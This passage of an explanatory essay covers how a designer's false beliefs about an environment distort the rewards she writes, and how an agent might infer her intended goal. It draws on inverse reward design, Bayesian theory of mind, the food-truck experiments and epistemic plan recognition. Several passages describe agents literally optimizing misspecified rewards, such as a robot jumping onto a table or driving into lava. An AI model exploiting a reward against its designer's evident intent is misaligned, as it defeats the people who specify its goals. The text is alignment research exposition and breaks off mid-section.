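# Inferring intended goals from a designer whose beliefs about the environment were wrong

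## How a designer's mistaken belief changes the reward she writes

Reinforcement learning trains agents, such as robots and game-playing programs, to find by trial and error the behavior that earns the highest numerical score. A designer defines this score, either by writing a formula or by rating and correcting the agent's behavior while a learning algorithm fits a formula to her responses. Both methods rely on her beliefs about the environment in which the agent will act. If some of those beliefs are false, an agent that maximizes the formula can produce an outcome nobody wanted.

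Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where a delivery robot is and whether its parcel is dry. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for every state and action. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states, actions, or steps from one state to the next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Because that total depends on both the reward function and the dynamics, changing the dynamics may change which policy is best even if the reward function stays the same.

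The *true model* is the environment's real dynamics, and the *designer's model* is the dynamics the designer believed in when she wrote the reward or gave the feedback. The *written reward* is the reward function she gave the agent (many papers call it the proxy reward), and the *intended reward* expresses what she wants to happen. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the door only through a corridor or across a yard. The designer believes the corridor is wet and the yard is dry, but the reverse is true. If she wants a dry parcel and so penalizes the robot for using the corridor, the penalty will send it across the wet yard.

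*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the usual account of why written and intended rewards differ, which is that a designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent ends up optimizing an approximation. A false belief can also make the two rewards differ. The designer of the delivery robot has a simple wish that she could easily state, but she chose a reward that would make the robot fulfil it if her beliefs about the environment were true, and they are not. The agent keeps learning about the environment after she has written the reward, and may learn the facts she lacked.

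### Four ways a false belief enters

People often reward a means without mentioning the end. In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against this, saying that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The participants wrote rewards for a small grid game in which an agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward for being fed would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97 percent of the participants went against the textbook's advice and added *shaping*, extra reward for steps along the way, such as quenching thirst.

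In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) object that shaping puts the designer's ideas about how to do a task into the reward. They propose listing a task's objectives, asking why each one matters, and repeating the question until only fundamental objectives remain. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". A belief about the world links the two objectives in each pair. Avoiding traffic saves time only if traffic is slow, and a car allowed to use an empty bus lane through the busiest street loses time by taking a detour.

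The 97 percent figure is good evidence that people readily write means into rewards, but it says little about how often they are wrong about whether the means work, because the participants knew the rules of the game. Most of their failures occurred because they rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent would add up the ratings over time. For example, one participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink until the game ended.

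What a designer leaves out of a reward can do as much damage as what she includes. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) points out that people may leave out states they think are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table, and states they think the robot is bound to reach. These omissions do no harm in the designer's model. If no policy can reach the tabletop, a penalty there doesn't change the value of any policy, and a bonus for something that happens whatever the robot does doesn't favor one policy over another. But in the true model the robot can jump, and a literal optimizer treats the missing penalty as zero, so it will jump whenever that saves time. A zero in a written reward can therefore mean either that the designer doesn't mind the state or that she never thought it could happen, and we can tell which only if we know her model.

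Designers also tune the weights of a reward in one environment and release the agent into another. Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means they picked weights, trained an agent, watched it, and adjusted the weights. The resulting weights suit the environment used for tuning. In the grid game, food and water were each in a corner, and the reward was supposed to work for every arrangement. Of the participants' rewards, 83 percent led to the right behavior when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

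For example, one participant gave the agent a reward of 1.0 per step when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. When the food is close to the water, the agent gains by getting food for the extra 0.5 per step. When the food is far away, the agent risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing its steady 0.5, so the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry. The experiment did not measure what participants believed about the layout, and they had been told to allow for all possible layouts. A designer who had seen only layouts with food and water in adjacent corners, and believed there were no others, would have had a better reason to write the same reward.

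A mistaken belief about what the agent did can also distort the feedback a person gives. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes they approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgment of the behavior the person believed she saw. If she approved while believing that the hand held the ball, the agent can infer that she wants the ball grasped and pursue that goal.

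Their formal version describes each stretch of behavior by the strength of certain features, such as "ball grasped". The behavior's true value to the person is the sum of each feature's actual strength times the value she puts on it. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths she *believes* are present. An agent that knows her beliefs can infer her values from her feedback, though some ambiguity may remain. For example, if two features always seem to her to occur together, the agent cannot tell from her approval which of them she likes. The ambiguity disappears when her beliefs, across everything she is shown, vary enough to span all the combinations of features that can occur.

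She can misjudge what the agent will do next just as she can misjudge what it did. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a person who compares two partial drives, one on a short road along a cliff and one on a long road well away from it. She prefers the cliff road because she expects the car to drive perfectly from there on. If the trained car wobbles, her preference has taught it to wobble at the edge. To capture this, they score each action by its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in that state, and they calculate the advantage for the policy that she imagines the agent will follow:

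P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(α·A₁) / [exp(α·A₁) + exp(α·A₂)]

Here A₁ and A₂ are the discounted sums of those imagined advantages over the two clips, and α measures how consistently she prefers the clip that scores higher. To her, the agent's later choices are part of the dynamics, because she can influence the current action but has to guess the later ones. When Dandekar and colleagues changed human participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities, the participants' preferences changed too.

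### Why a reward on outcomes can survive

A designer with false beliefs about the dynamics can still write a reward that works if she rewards only the outcome. If she had given the delivery robot 3 points for a dry parcel and left the corridor out of the reward, her error about which route was wet would have done no harm. The robot would have used the true model to search for a dry route and found the corridor.

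Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behavior, but the mathematics applies to written rewards too. They start from an older result about shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for each step the quantity

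γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving. This works under any dynamics, as long as "next state" means the state that the agent really reaches. Now let the designer attach the bonus to the action instead, and calculate the next state from her own model. If her model is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the agent collects a bonus for progress that it has not made, the payments no longer cancel, and the best policy may change with them.

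Two theorems follow. When the intended and learned rewards both depend only on states, a learned reward that produces the right behavior under one suitable set of dynamics does so under all dynamics. Conversely, any reward that produces the right behavior under all dynamics must depend only on states. Fu and colleagues also tested the idea by learning rewards in one simulated environment and optimizing them in another with very different dynamics. State-only rewards still gave optimal or nearly optimal behavior, while methods that did not account for reward shaping failed.

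The theorem requires dynamics rich enough to separate a state's own value from the value of what follows it. A single delivery doesn't meet this condition, because each route leads to exactly one ending. A penalty for standing in the corridor depends only on the state, yet it stops reflecting the designer's goal when her belief about the environment is wrong. To guard against that error, she has to reward the ending she cares about, which is a stricter requirement than writing a reward on states.

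Rewarding only final outcomes is hard in practice. Such rewards are often sparse, giving the agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, which is why designers shape them. A designer will also leave out any outcome she thinks is impossible, however carefully she lists the others. Many outcomes are also hard to measure. Shi and Knox advise designers to replace an outcome that the agent cannot observe during training with one of its earlier causes, and their procedure for choosing reward terms counts an outcome as covered once all its direct causes are covered. Both steps require a correct account of what causes what. If the designer supplies that account, her false belief enters the reward again.

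### Interpreting in one model, planning in another

Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward *human-sufficient* if every policy that the designer expects it to produce would meet her expectations in her own model. Such a reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent's model violates at least one of those expectations. The corridor penalty is both, so the designer sees nothing to correct, and asking her to check it again may not help.

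Most methods that learn rewards from people do not represent the designer's own model of the environment. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, describe the common practice of treating her model as equal to the true one, which amounts to a *matched-model assumption*. They give the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. An algorithm that assumes these people know the shortcut is safe can explain the detour only by adjusting the reward, so it infers that they prefer long paths.

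How much this matters depends on the size of the error. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm can guarantee a learned reward with exactly the right optimal policies only if it has the right dynamics. They add that when the assumed dynamics are close to the right ones, the learned reward will presumably lead to similar policies. This offers some reassurance if a designer is slightly wrong about the friction of a floor, but none if she mistakes the wet route for the dry one.

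The proposal under test uses the two models for different steps. The agent first interprets the written reward in the designer's model, estimating what she could have wanted given that this reward looked to her like a good way to get it. It then uses the true model to plan how to bring that about.

Usually the agent does not know the designer's model and has to estimate it along with her goal, a task known as *joint inference*. Write w for the written reward, r for a candidate intended reward and m for a candidate designer's model. Bayes' rule gives

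P(r, m | w) ∝ P(w | r, m) · P(r, m)

The last factor is the agent's prior, meaning how plausible it found each combination of goal and belief before it saw the written reward. The factor before it is the probability that a designer with goal r and beliefs m would write w. A convenient form for it comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who assumed that the agent knows which environment the designer had in mind; here that environment becomes the unknown m:

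P(w | r, m) = exp(β·V(w; r, m)) / Σ exp(β·V(w′; r, m))

V(w; r, m) is the value, under r, of the behavior she expects from the agent if she gives it w and the world works as m describes. The sum runs over every reward w′ she could have written. β measures how reliably she chooses the reward that looks best to her, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost always choosing that reward when β is large. The agent finds the probability of each goal r by summing P(r, m | w) over all models m. It then picks the policy with the highest expected value in the true model, weighting each goal by its probability.

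The likelihood does not depend on the true model. The true model can affect the interpretation only through the prior, since a designer is more likely to believe something if it is true. The matched-model assumption is the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on m being the true model. The prior generally matters a lot, because no amount of this evidence can separate the designer's goals from her beliefs without an assumption about one or the other.

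### The corridor and the yard

The delivery robot is penalized for using the corridor, and it knows that the corridor is dry and the yard is wet. Its designer wants either a dry parcel or an empty corridor (perhaps because patients are asleep along it), and the robot initially considers these goals equally likely. She could have penalized either the corridor or the yard, and she expects the robot to take whichever route she leaves free. Success is worth 3 to her and failure 0. With β set to 1, she picks each penalty with probability proportional to exp(the value she expects from it). Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, she picks the penalty she thinks will work with probability 20.1/21.1, or 0.953, and the other with probability 0.047.

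| She wants | She believes | Value she expects from penalizing the corridor | Value she expects from penalizing the yard | Probability that she penalizes the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry parcel | Corridor dry, yard wet (true) | 0 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Dry parcel | Corridor wet, yard dry (false) | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| Empty corridor | Corridor dry, yard wet (true) | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| Empty corridor | Corridor wet, yard dry (false) | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |

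Suppose the robot makes the matched-model assumption. A designer who knew the facts and wanted a dry parcel would rarely have penalized the dry route, so the probability of "dry parcel" falls to 0.047/(0.047 + 0.953), or about 0.05. The robot is 95 percent sure that she wants the corridor clear, so it sets off across the yard.

If the robot is instead certain that she had the two routes the wrong way round, it compares 0.953 with 0.953, and the probability of "dry parcel" stays at 0.50. She would have written the same penalty for either goal, so the robot learns nothing from it about which one she has.

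Assume a mistaken designer is as likely as a well-informed one. A designer who wants a dry parcel then penalizes the corridor with probability 0.50, the average of 0.047 if she is well informed and 0.953 if she is mistaken. One who wants the corridor empty penalizes it with probability 0.953 whatever she believes about the wet. Given the penalty, the probability that the designer wants a dry parcel is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.953), or 0.34. The penalty also raises the probability that she is mistaken from 0.50 to 0.66, because a well-informed designer who wants a dry parcel would rarely penalize the corridor.

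Modeling the designer's belief restores the uncertainty that the matched-model assumption wrongly removed, but it does not settle what she wants. With the probability of "dry parcel" at 0.34, the robot still does better to cross the yard, which has an expected value of 1.97 against 1.03 for the corridor. Even if it were certain of her mistake, the two routes would only be equal in value. To prefer the corridor, the robot needs more information, such as prior knowledge of what people in her position want. Suppose four designers in five care about dry parcels and one in five about empty corridors. With even odds of a mistake, the probability of "dry parcel" after the penalty is then 0.68, and the robot takes the corridor. Under the matched-model assumption, the same prior yields 0.17, so the robot crosses the yard and the parcel gets wet.

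## Food trucks and moved objects: reading goals from people with false beliefs

The delivery robot could not infer from one penalty whether its designer wanted a dry parcel or an empty corridor. People face similar ambiguity when they explain someone else's behavior, and they often resolve it by watching what that person does next. Psychologists call the underlying ability *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to someone to explain or predict their actions.

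*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open. But he may be almost sure it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be looking for the drop box. Since a strong desire for a book can explain the walk even if he has little belief that the library is open, an observer has to estimate his desires and beliefs together.

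### The student who turned back

To study how people do this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may stay empty. In the most revealing animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck. Although the Mexican truck never appears in this animation, people who watched it judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

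The student walks past the Korean truck, which shows that he wants one of the others and thinks he has a fair chance of finding it. He then leaves the Lebanese truck, so he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese. The detour therefore makes sense only if he wanted Mexican food. An observer who assumed that the student knew where every truck was could not explain the detour, because a student who knew this and ended up eating Korean food would have gone straight to the Korean truck.

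The effort of walking is what ties the belief to the desire. Suppose that the student is standing at the Korean truck, that the far spot is 10 steps away, that each step costs him 1, and that he cannot see the spot until he reaches it. Let p be the probability he gives to finding his favorite truck there, and g how much more he values it than the Korean one. If he finds it, he gains g − 10. If he doesn't, he has walked 20 steps for nothing. So the detour is worth making when

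p·(g + 10) > 20

A student who is 90 percent sure of finding the truck needs to prefer it by only about 12 to make the detour, while one who is 25 percent sure needs to prefer it by 70. We can't tell from the detour alone which student we are watching, but we can rule out one who doubts the truck will be there and barely prefers it.

Baker and colleagues' full model describes the student with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which is a Markov decision process in which the person acting cannot see the whole state. He starts with a probability b(y) for each possible arrangement y of the trucks, and revises it as new parts of the campus come into view:

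new b(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) · old b(y)

Here x is where he is standing and o is what he sees from there. He then chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected value, the same rule that described how a designer chooses a reward. To infer his initial beliefs and how much he values each truck, the observer takes every combination of the two from a grid, calculates how probable his walk would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule.

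### How closely the model matches people

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the model with more alternatives. Their first experiment seems to be a new analysis of the 2011 ratings rather than a replication, since both papers report using 78 animations and excluding one of 17 participants. In a new second experiment, they showed 176 people the path of someone searching for a food cart, but not the carts. Participants knew which food the searcher preferred and that some carts might be closed, and had to work out where each cart was.

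The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 | Cart locations, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person knows the facts | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| The person never updates her beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
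| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row shows the matched-model assumption applied to a pedestrian. A model with this assumption was bound to do badly on beliefs, because it cannot represent a belief that differs from the truth. Its score on desires is more informative, because the drop from 0.91 to 0.72 measures how much observers' answers about what the student wanted would have changed if they had ignored his beliefs.

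The evidence is weaker for beliefs. A simple rule that inferred the student's beliefs from the direction he moved, with weights fitted to people's ratings, did about as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78), although its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. The same approach did badly on desires and on the locations of the carts. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to read because movements point to them less directly. For example, reaching for a glass is a more direct sign that someone wants a drink than of what she thinks is in the glass.

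The second experiment also shows that observers can use a person's behavior to learn about the world, because the searcher could see the carts and the observers could not. An agent reading a reward should likewise consider that a penalty that looks like a mistake may come from a designer who knows something the agent has missed.

All these scores measure agreement with human observers. The student was a shape on a screen with no real desires, so the experiments cannot show whether the observers or the model would be right about a real person. Baker and colleagues think that people may judge others well when the task is walking to food, an ancient problem that humans solve efficiently, but may wrongly expect the same efficiency in other tasks. That expectation probably fails for writing rewards, as the mistakes of Booth and colleagues' participants suggest.

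In five of the animations, the student took the longer way around to check the hidden spot, which no combination of beliefs and desires could justify. These five produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011. A model that treats every action as sensible cannot account for a careless mistake, and may instead attribute a strange belief to the person who made it.

### One walk and two favorite restaurants

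Baker and colleagues wanted to explain how people infer each other's mental states, whereas Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wanted software that could learn what people value from their choices. They objected to the common practice of treating every departure from the best choice as random noise. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes a systematic error, and an algorithm that treats it as random will infer that he wants to smoke.

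Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, which it represents by *hyperbolic discounting*. This divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. A person who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 when day 30 comes. Some people in the model foresee that they will give in and plan around it, while others don't. From a few walks through a small neighborhood, the algorithm estimates a person's beliefs, how much she likes each restaurant, how impatient she is, whether she foresees giving in, and how noisy her choices are.

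In one example, a woman walks to a vegetarian cafe, taking a long route past a noodle shop instead of a shorter one past a donut store. The noodle shop is closed that day. If she knew this, we can't infer from her route whether she likes noodles, and she may have gone the long way to avoid the donuts. If she thought the shop was open, the best explanation is that she wanted noodles and settled for the cafe.

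We can calculate this if we leave out the donuts and assume she is equally likely to like noodles or the cafe best. A noodle lover who thinks the shop is open expects to gain 3 units by taking the long route. Anyone else expects to lose 3 units, because the route is longer and she expects to end up at the cafe anyway. With the noise parameter set to 1, the noodle lover who thinks the shop is open takes the long route with probability 0.953, and anyone else takes it with probability 0.047.

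If the observer is certain that the woman knew the shop was closed, her walk is equally unlikely whether or not she likes noodles best, so the probability that she does stays at 0.50. If he is certain that she thought it was open, that probability rises to 0.95. If he initially thinks there is a 0.50 probability that she was mistaken, the walk raises both that probability and the probability that she likes noodles best to 0.91.

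This is a much better result than the delivery robot's. The robot was certain of its designer's mistake, but that didn't help it infer her goal. In the restaurant example, people with the same false belief but different tastes take different routes. Knowing about someone's mistake reveals her goal only if people with other goals would have acted differently under the same mistake.

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges. They asked 40 people to explain the long walk without telling them anything about the walker's knowledge or tastes. The participants and the model had the same top three types of explanation, and explanations based on false beliefs or preferences ranked above those based on temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person really preferred the cafe,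 and 54 percent of the participants agreed. With a margin of 7 points either way, that percentage is compatible with an even split, but it does show that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the favorite.

Imperfect knowledge can even make preferences easier to learn. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions and care differently about false positives and false negatives. It proves that observers can identify this trade-off more easily when the decisions are more uncertain. A doctor who is 99 percent sure that a patient is ill will treat him however much she dislikes needless treatment. We learn far more about how she weighs the two errors from her decision when she is 30 percent sure. But the result is about people who are unsure, and a designer who is confident and wrong is like the doctor at 99 percent,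 so we learn less about her preferences from her choices.

### Keeping track of who saw what

An observer who has been in the room all along can keep track of who saw what, so she doesn't have to guess people's beliefs from their behavior. Psychologists use the *Sally-Anne task* to test whether children can do this. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child passes by saying that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

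*Epistemic planning* is a branch of automated planning that represents what each agent knows or believes, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Many of its methods use *dynamic epistemic logic*, which describes how events change beliefs. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2018) expressed the Sally-Anne task in this logic. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) built a version of it into a humanoid robot.

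The logic starts from *possible worlds*, which are ways things could be, and one of them is the actual world. For each person, arrows lead from a world to the worlds she considers possible when she is in it. Sally believes the marble is in the basket if it is there in every world her arrows reach from the actual one. To find out what Anne believes about Sally's beliefs, we follow Anne's arrows and then Sally's. Nested beliefs are therefore no harder to express than simple ones, however deep the nesting.

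When something happens, the robot makes two copies of all the worlds, leaves one copy alone and applies the change to the other. The actual world is now in the changed copy. People who saw the event get arrows that stay inside the changed copy. People who missed it get arrows from the changed copy to the unchanged one.

Before Sally leaves, the model has a single world, with the marble in the basket, and everyone's arrows loop back to it. Her departure changes only who can see whom. When Anne moves the marble, the model needs two worlds. In the actual world, the marble is in the box, and Anne's arrow loops back to that world. Sally's arrow leads to the old world, where the marble is in the basket. Anne's arrow in the old world also loops back to it, so the model also implies that Sally believes that *Anne* believes the marble is in the basket.

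Dissing and Bolander tested this with colored cubes, numbered boxes and 50 people who did not know the robot. The robot correctly identified the false belief in all 25 trials. In most trials, though, someone had to repeat an action that the cameras had missed, usually because a cube had moved too fast. The robot's reasoning was reliable as long as its record of events was correct. It updated and answered in real time, 50 times a second.

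The robot also passed a harder task that nobody had programmed it for. Two people each moved the cube to box 2 while the other was out of the room, and between those moves a third person put it back in box 1. Both then correctly believed the cube was in box 2, but each wrongly thought the other believed it was in box 1.

This kind of model treats belief as all or nothing, so it cannot represent a Sally who is 70 percent sure. Dissing and Bolander add that the standard logic cannot describe someone recovering from a false belief, as Sally does when she looks into the basket. The model would need to rank worlds by plausibility to do that. They also assumed that the robot itself was never wrong about the facts.

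### What a helper does about a false belief

Dissing and Bolander's robot uses its record of people's beliefs to decide when to speak. If a person says she has come for a certain cube, the robot tells her where it is only if she doesn't already believe it is there. If she reaches toward a box, the robot takes this as a sign that she wants something she believes is inside, and speaks up if that object has been moved. The robot doesn't infer a goal from a longer series of actions in either case.

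Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, add that step. In their example, Alice buys a cake and sets off for a party, but she has the wrong address. Her plan would work if her beliefs were true, but it fails if the observer's are. They call such a plan *ill-formed*, and a plan that would fail in both cases *incoherent*. When a plan is ill-formed, a helper can still identify a goal to help with. When it is incoherent, the helper has reason to think its account of Alice's beliefs is wrong and should ask her. By this standard, the corridor penalty of a designer who wants a dry parcel is ill-formed.

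The recognizer begins with a list of candidate goals. For each one, it asks a planner for two plans that would achieve the goal according to Alice's beliefs: the cheapest plan that includes the actions it has seen, and the cheapest that doesn't. If Δ is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second, then

P(observed actions | goal) ≈ exp(−βΔ) / [1 + exp(−βΔ)]

With β set to 1, a goal for which the observed actions save 2 steps gets 0.88, and a goal for which they waste 4 steps gets 0.02. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into a probability for each goal. The approach combines the two traditions, using logic to represent beliefs and probability to choose between goals. It takes the beliefs as given, whereas Baker's model estimates them.

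Shvo and colleagues measured how much goal recognition depends on getting the actor's beliefs right. In a simulated rescue, Eve heads for the place where she thinks Alice is, not knowing that Alice has moved. Bob watches and tries to identify Eve's destination. The researchers ran 20 such problems, each with two versions of Bob. When Bob knew that Eve was mistaken, he ranked her true destination first in 90 percent of the problems after seeing a tenth of her actions, and in all of them after seeing three tenths. When he assumed that she knew where Alice was, those figures fell to 10 and 15 percent. He could even conclude that Eve was coming to see him, because she was walking away from Alice's real position. The gap is this wide partly because each problem depended on a single belief, and the researchers note that other observers with wrong beliefs could do much better or worse.

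Once the helper knows the goal and the mistake, it can correct the belief or change the world to fit it. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022), in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, describe a rescue worker, Bob, who is about to fetch a medical kit from room A when it is in room B. His assistant can tell him so, or carry the kit to room A before he gets there. Their algorithm works backwards through Bob's plan to find what must be true at the start for the plan to succeed. It then looks for a short sequence of actions after which Bob and the assistant agree on whether the plan will work. In tests that allowed both kinds of help, the assistant spoke in 74 percent of cases, mainly because telling someone a fact usually took one action and moving things took several.

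In an online study with 40 people, none had a workable plan before the assistant's message and all had one afterwards. The researchers had given the participants the false information that the message corrected, so the result shows that the algorithm picked out the relevant fact, but not that it could have discovered what a stranger believed.

A robot that aims only to agree with a person about whether her plan will work can fail to help her. In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022), a robot watches Alice put a bowl in one cabinet and leave. Bob then moves it to another. When Alice returns and takes out a can of soup, the robot infers that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in the first cabinet. The robot could end their disagreement about her plan by telling her that the bowl isn't there and then hiding it somewhere else. They would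 then agree that her plan won't work, but she would still have no bowl. The researchers therefore also require that at least one plan for her goal works and that she believes it works. To meet this requirement, the robot tells her where the bowl is or puts it back.

The researchers partly staged the physical help in the videos for *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*. They scripted the robot's arm movements, put a phone charger in its hand and closed a door themselves. The project therefore provides evidence about reasoning, but little about whether a robot can carry out the help it plans.

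The main computational burden is planning with beliefs about beliefs. In general, deciding whether a plan exists is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Practical planners restrict the logic, for example by ruling out beliefs of the form "it is in A or in B", and limit how deeply beliefs can nest. Even then, the recognizer has to call the planner twice for every candidate goal. In one of Shvo and colleagues' small test problems, with seven goals, one planner took about 4 seconds with beliefs one level deep and almost 10 minutes with beliefs three levels deep. Another planner solved the same problems in less than half a second, but hit its 30-minute limit on a larger version when it had to account for every action. With a faster setting that accepted longer plans than necessary, the recognizer often picked the wrong goal, because the formula relies on accurate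 plan lengths.

Interpreting a designer's reward rarely needs such depth. The agent needs one or two levels to represent what she believes about the environment and perhaps what she believes about the agent. In the rescue problem with the medical kit, finding plans took about 2 seconds at the two shallowest depths and 26 minutes at a depth of five.

A helper with a body also has to decide where to be. Staying close to a person makes her goal easier to predict, but the helper may have to leave the room to fetch what she needs. A helper that recognizes the goal first and plans its help afterwards does not account for this conflict.

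### When the evidence is a written reward

Designers can be in Sally's position. Suppose the corridor was wet on Monday, when the designer wrote her penalty. On Tuesday, while she was away, someone mopped it dry and a burst pipe flooded the yard. A robot that recorded these events and knew she had missed them could tell, without guessing, that she falsely believed the corridor was still wet and the yard still dry.

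Evidence about the designer's beliefs would help the robot less than such evidence helps in the Sally-Anne task, where we know that Sally wants her marble and only her belief is in question. The robot doesn't know what its designer wants. If its record raises the probability that she is mistaken from 50 to 90 percent, the probability that she wants a dry parcel rises only from 0.34 to 0.475. The robot needs other evidence of her goal, and a written reward lacks much of what made the goals of the student and the restaurant walker easy to infer.

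The student's decision to turn back showed that he wanted Mexican food and not Lebanese. If the animation had stopped as he disappeared behind the building, observers could not have told which of the two he wanted. In the 2017 analysis, both the model's and the participants' inferences were weaker for unfinished paths than for finished ones. A designer who writes a reward and then leaves gives the agent similarly incomplete evidence. She has acted on her belief, but the agent doesn't see her discover that it is false.

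Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, found a similar pattern in how people read emotions. In every condition, participants could infer what someone had wanted. When she had watched an outcome without causing it, their ability to infer what she had believed depended on whether they saw only her reaction to the outcome or also her reaction to what she had expected. Someone inferring a designer's goals from a written reward sees neither reaction.

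A single reaction from the designer could be more informative than a lot of reasoning about the reward. Suppose the designer sees the delivery robot set off across the wet yard, and she would object with probability 0.95 if she wanted a dry parcel and 0.05 if she wanted the corridor empty. If she objects, the probability that she wanted a dry parcel rises from 0.34 to 0.91, and the robot should take the corridor.

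A designer's choice of penalty also lacks the evidence that effort provides. The student's detour was informative because walking took effort, and the model that treated walking as effortless lost nearly all its ability to predict what people thought he believed. Writing a penalty of −10 takes no more effort than writing −1. The size of a penalty may still indicate how much the designer cares, but it also depends on how bad she expects the consequences to be, so it reflects both her desires and her beliefs.

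However, a reward may have many parts, and their pattern can be evidence of the designer's goal, much as a series of actions would be. In a building with ten routes, for example, the agent may know from an old report which four the designer believes are wet, and see that she has penalized exactly those four. If she had chosen four routes for reasons unrelated to water, the chance of her choosing the same four would be only 1 in 210. The match is strong evidence that she wants to keep things dry, even if all four routes have since dried out.

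The agent can make this inference only because it has the old report. People watching the student could see on the screen which parts of the campus he could see, and Dissing and Bolander's robot watched people come and go. An agent that receives a reward file usually has no such record of what its designer had seen. The best substitute may be the environment in which she tested the reward.

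## The lava robot: interpreting a reward by the world it was tested in

Designers usually tune a reward until they like what the agent does in a test environment. So an agent that knows that environment can work out what behavior the reward produced there and treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named this inference *inverse reward design*.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so her reward favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then goes to work somewhere with lava. Alice never considered lava, so the value her reward gives it is arbitrary, and if Rob optimizes that reward literally, he may drive into the lava. Since her test environment had no lava, a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behavior there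 as the one she wrote. Rob should therefore treat the two rewards as equally good guesses at what she meant.

The example works best if lava does not destroy the robot. If it did, a robot that knew this and was rewarded for reaching its destination would avoid lava even without a penalty for touching it. Daniel Filan, interviewing the lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for the podcast AXRP (2021), suggested a version in which the robot can cross the lava, but people who touch the robot afterwards burn their hands.

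### Comparing a reward with the ones she didn't write

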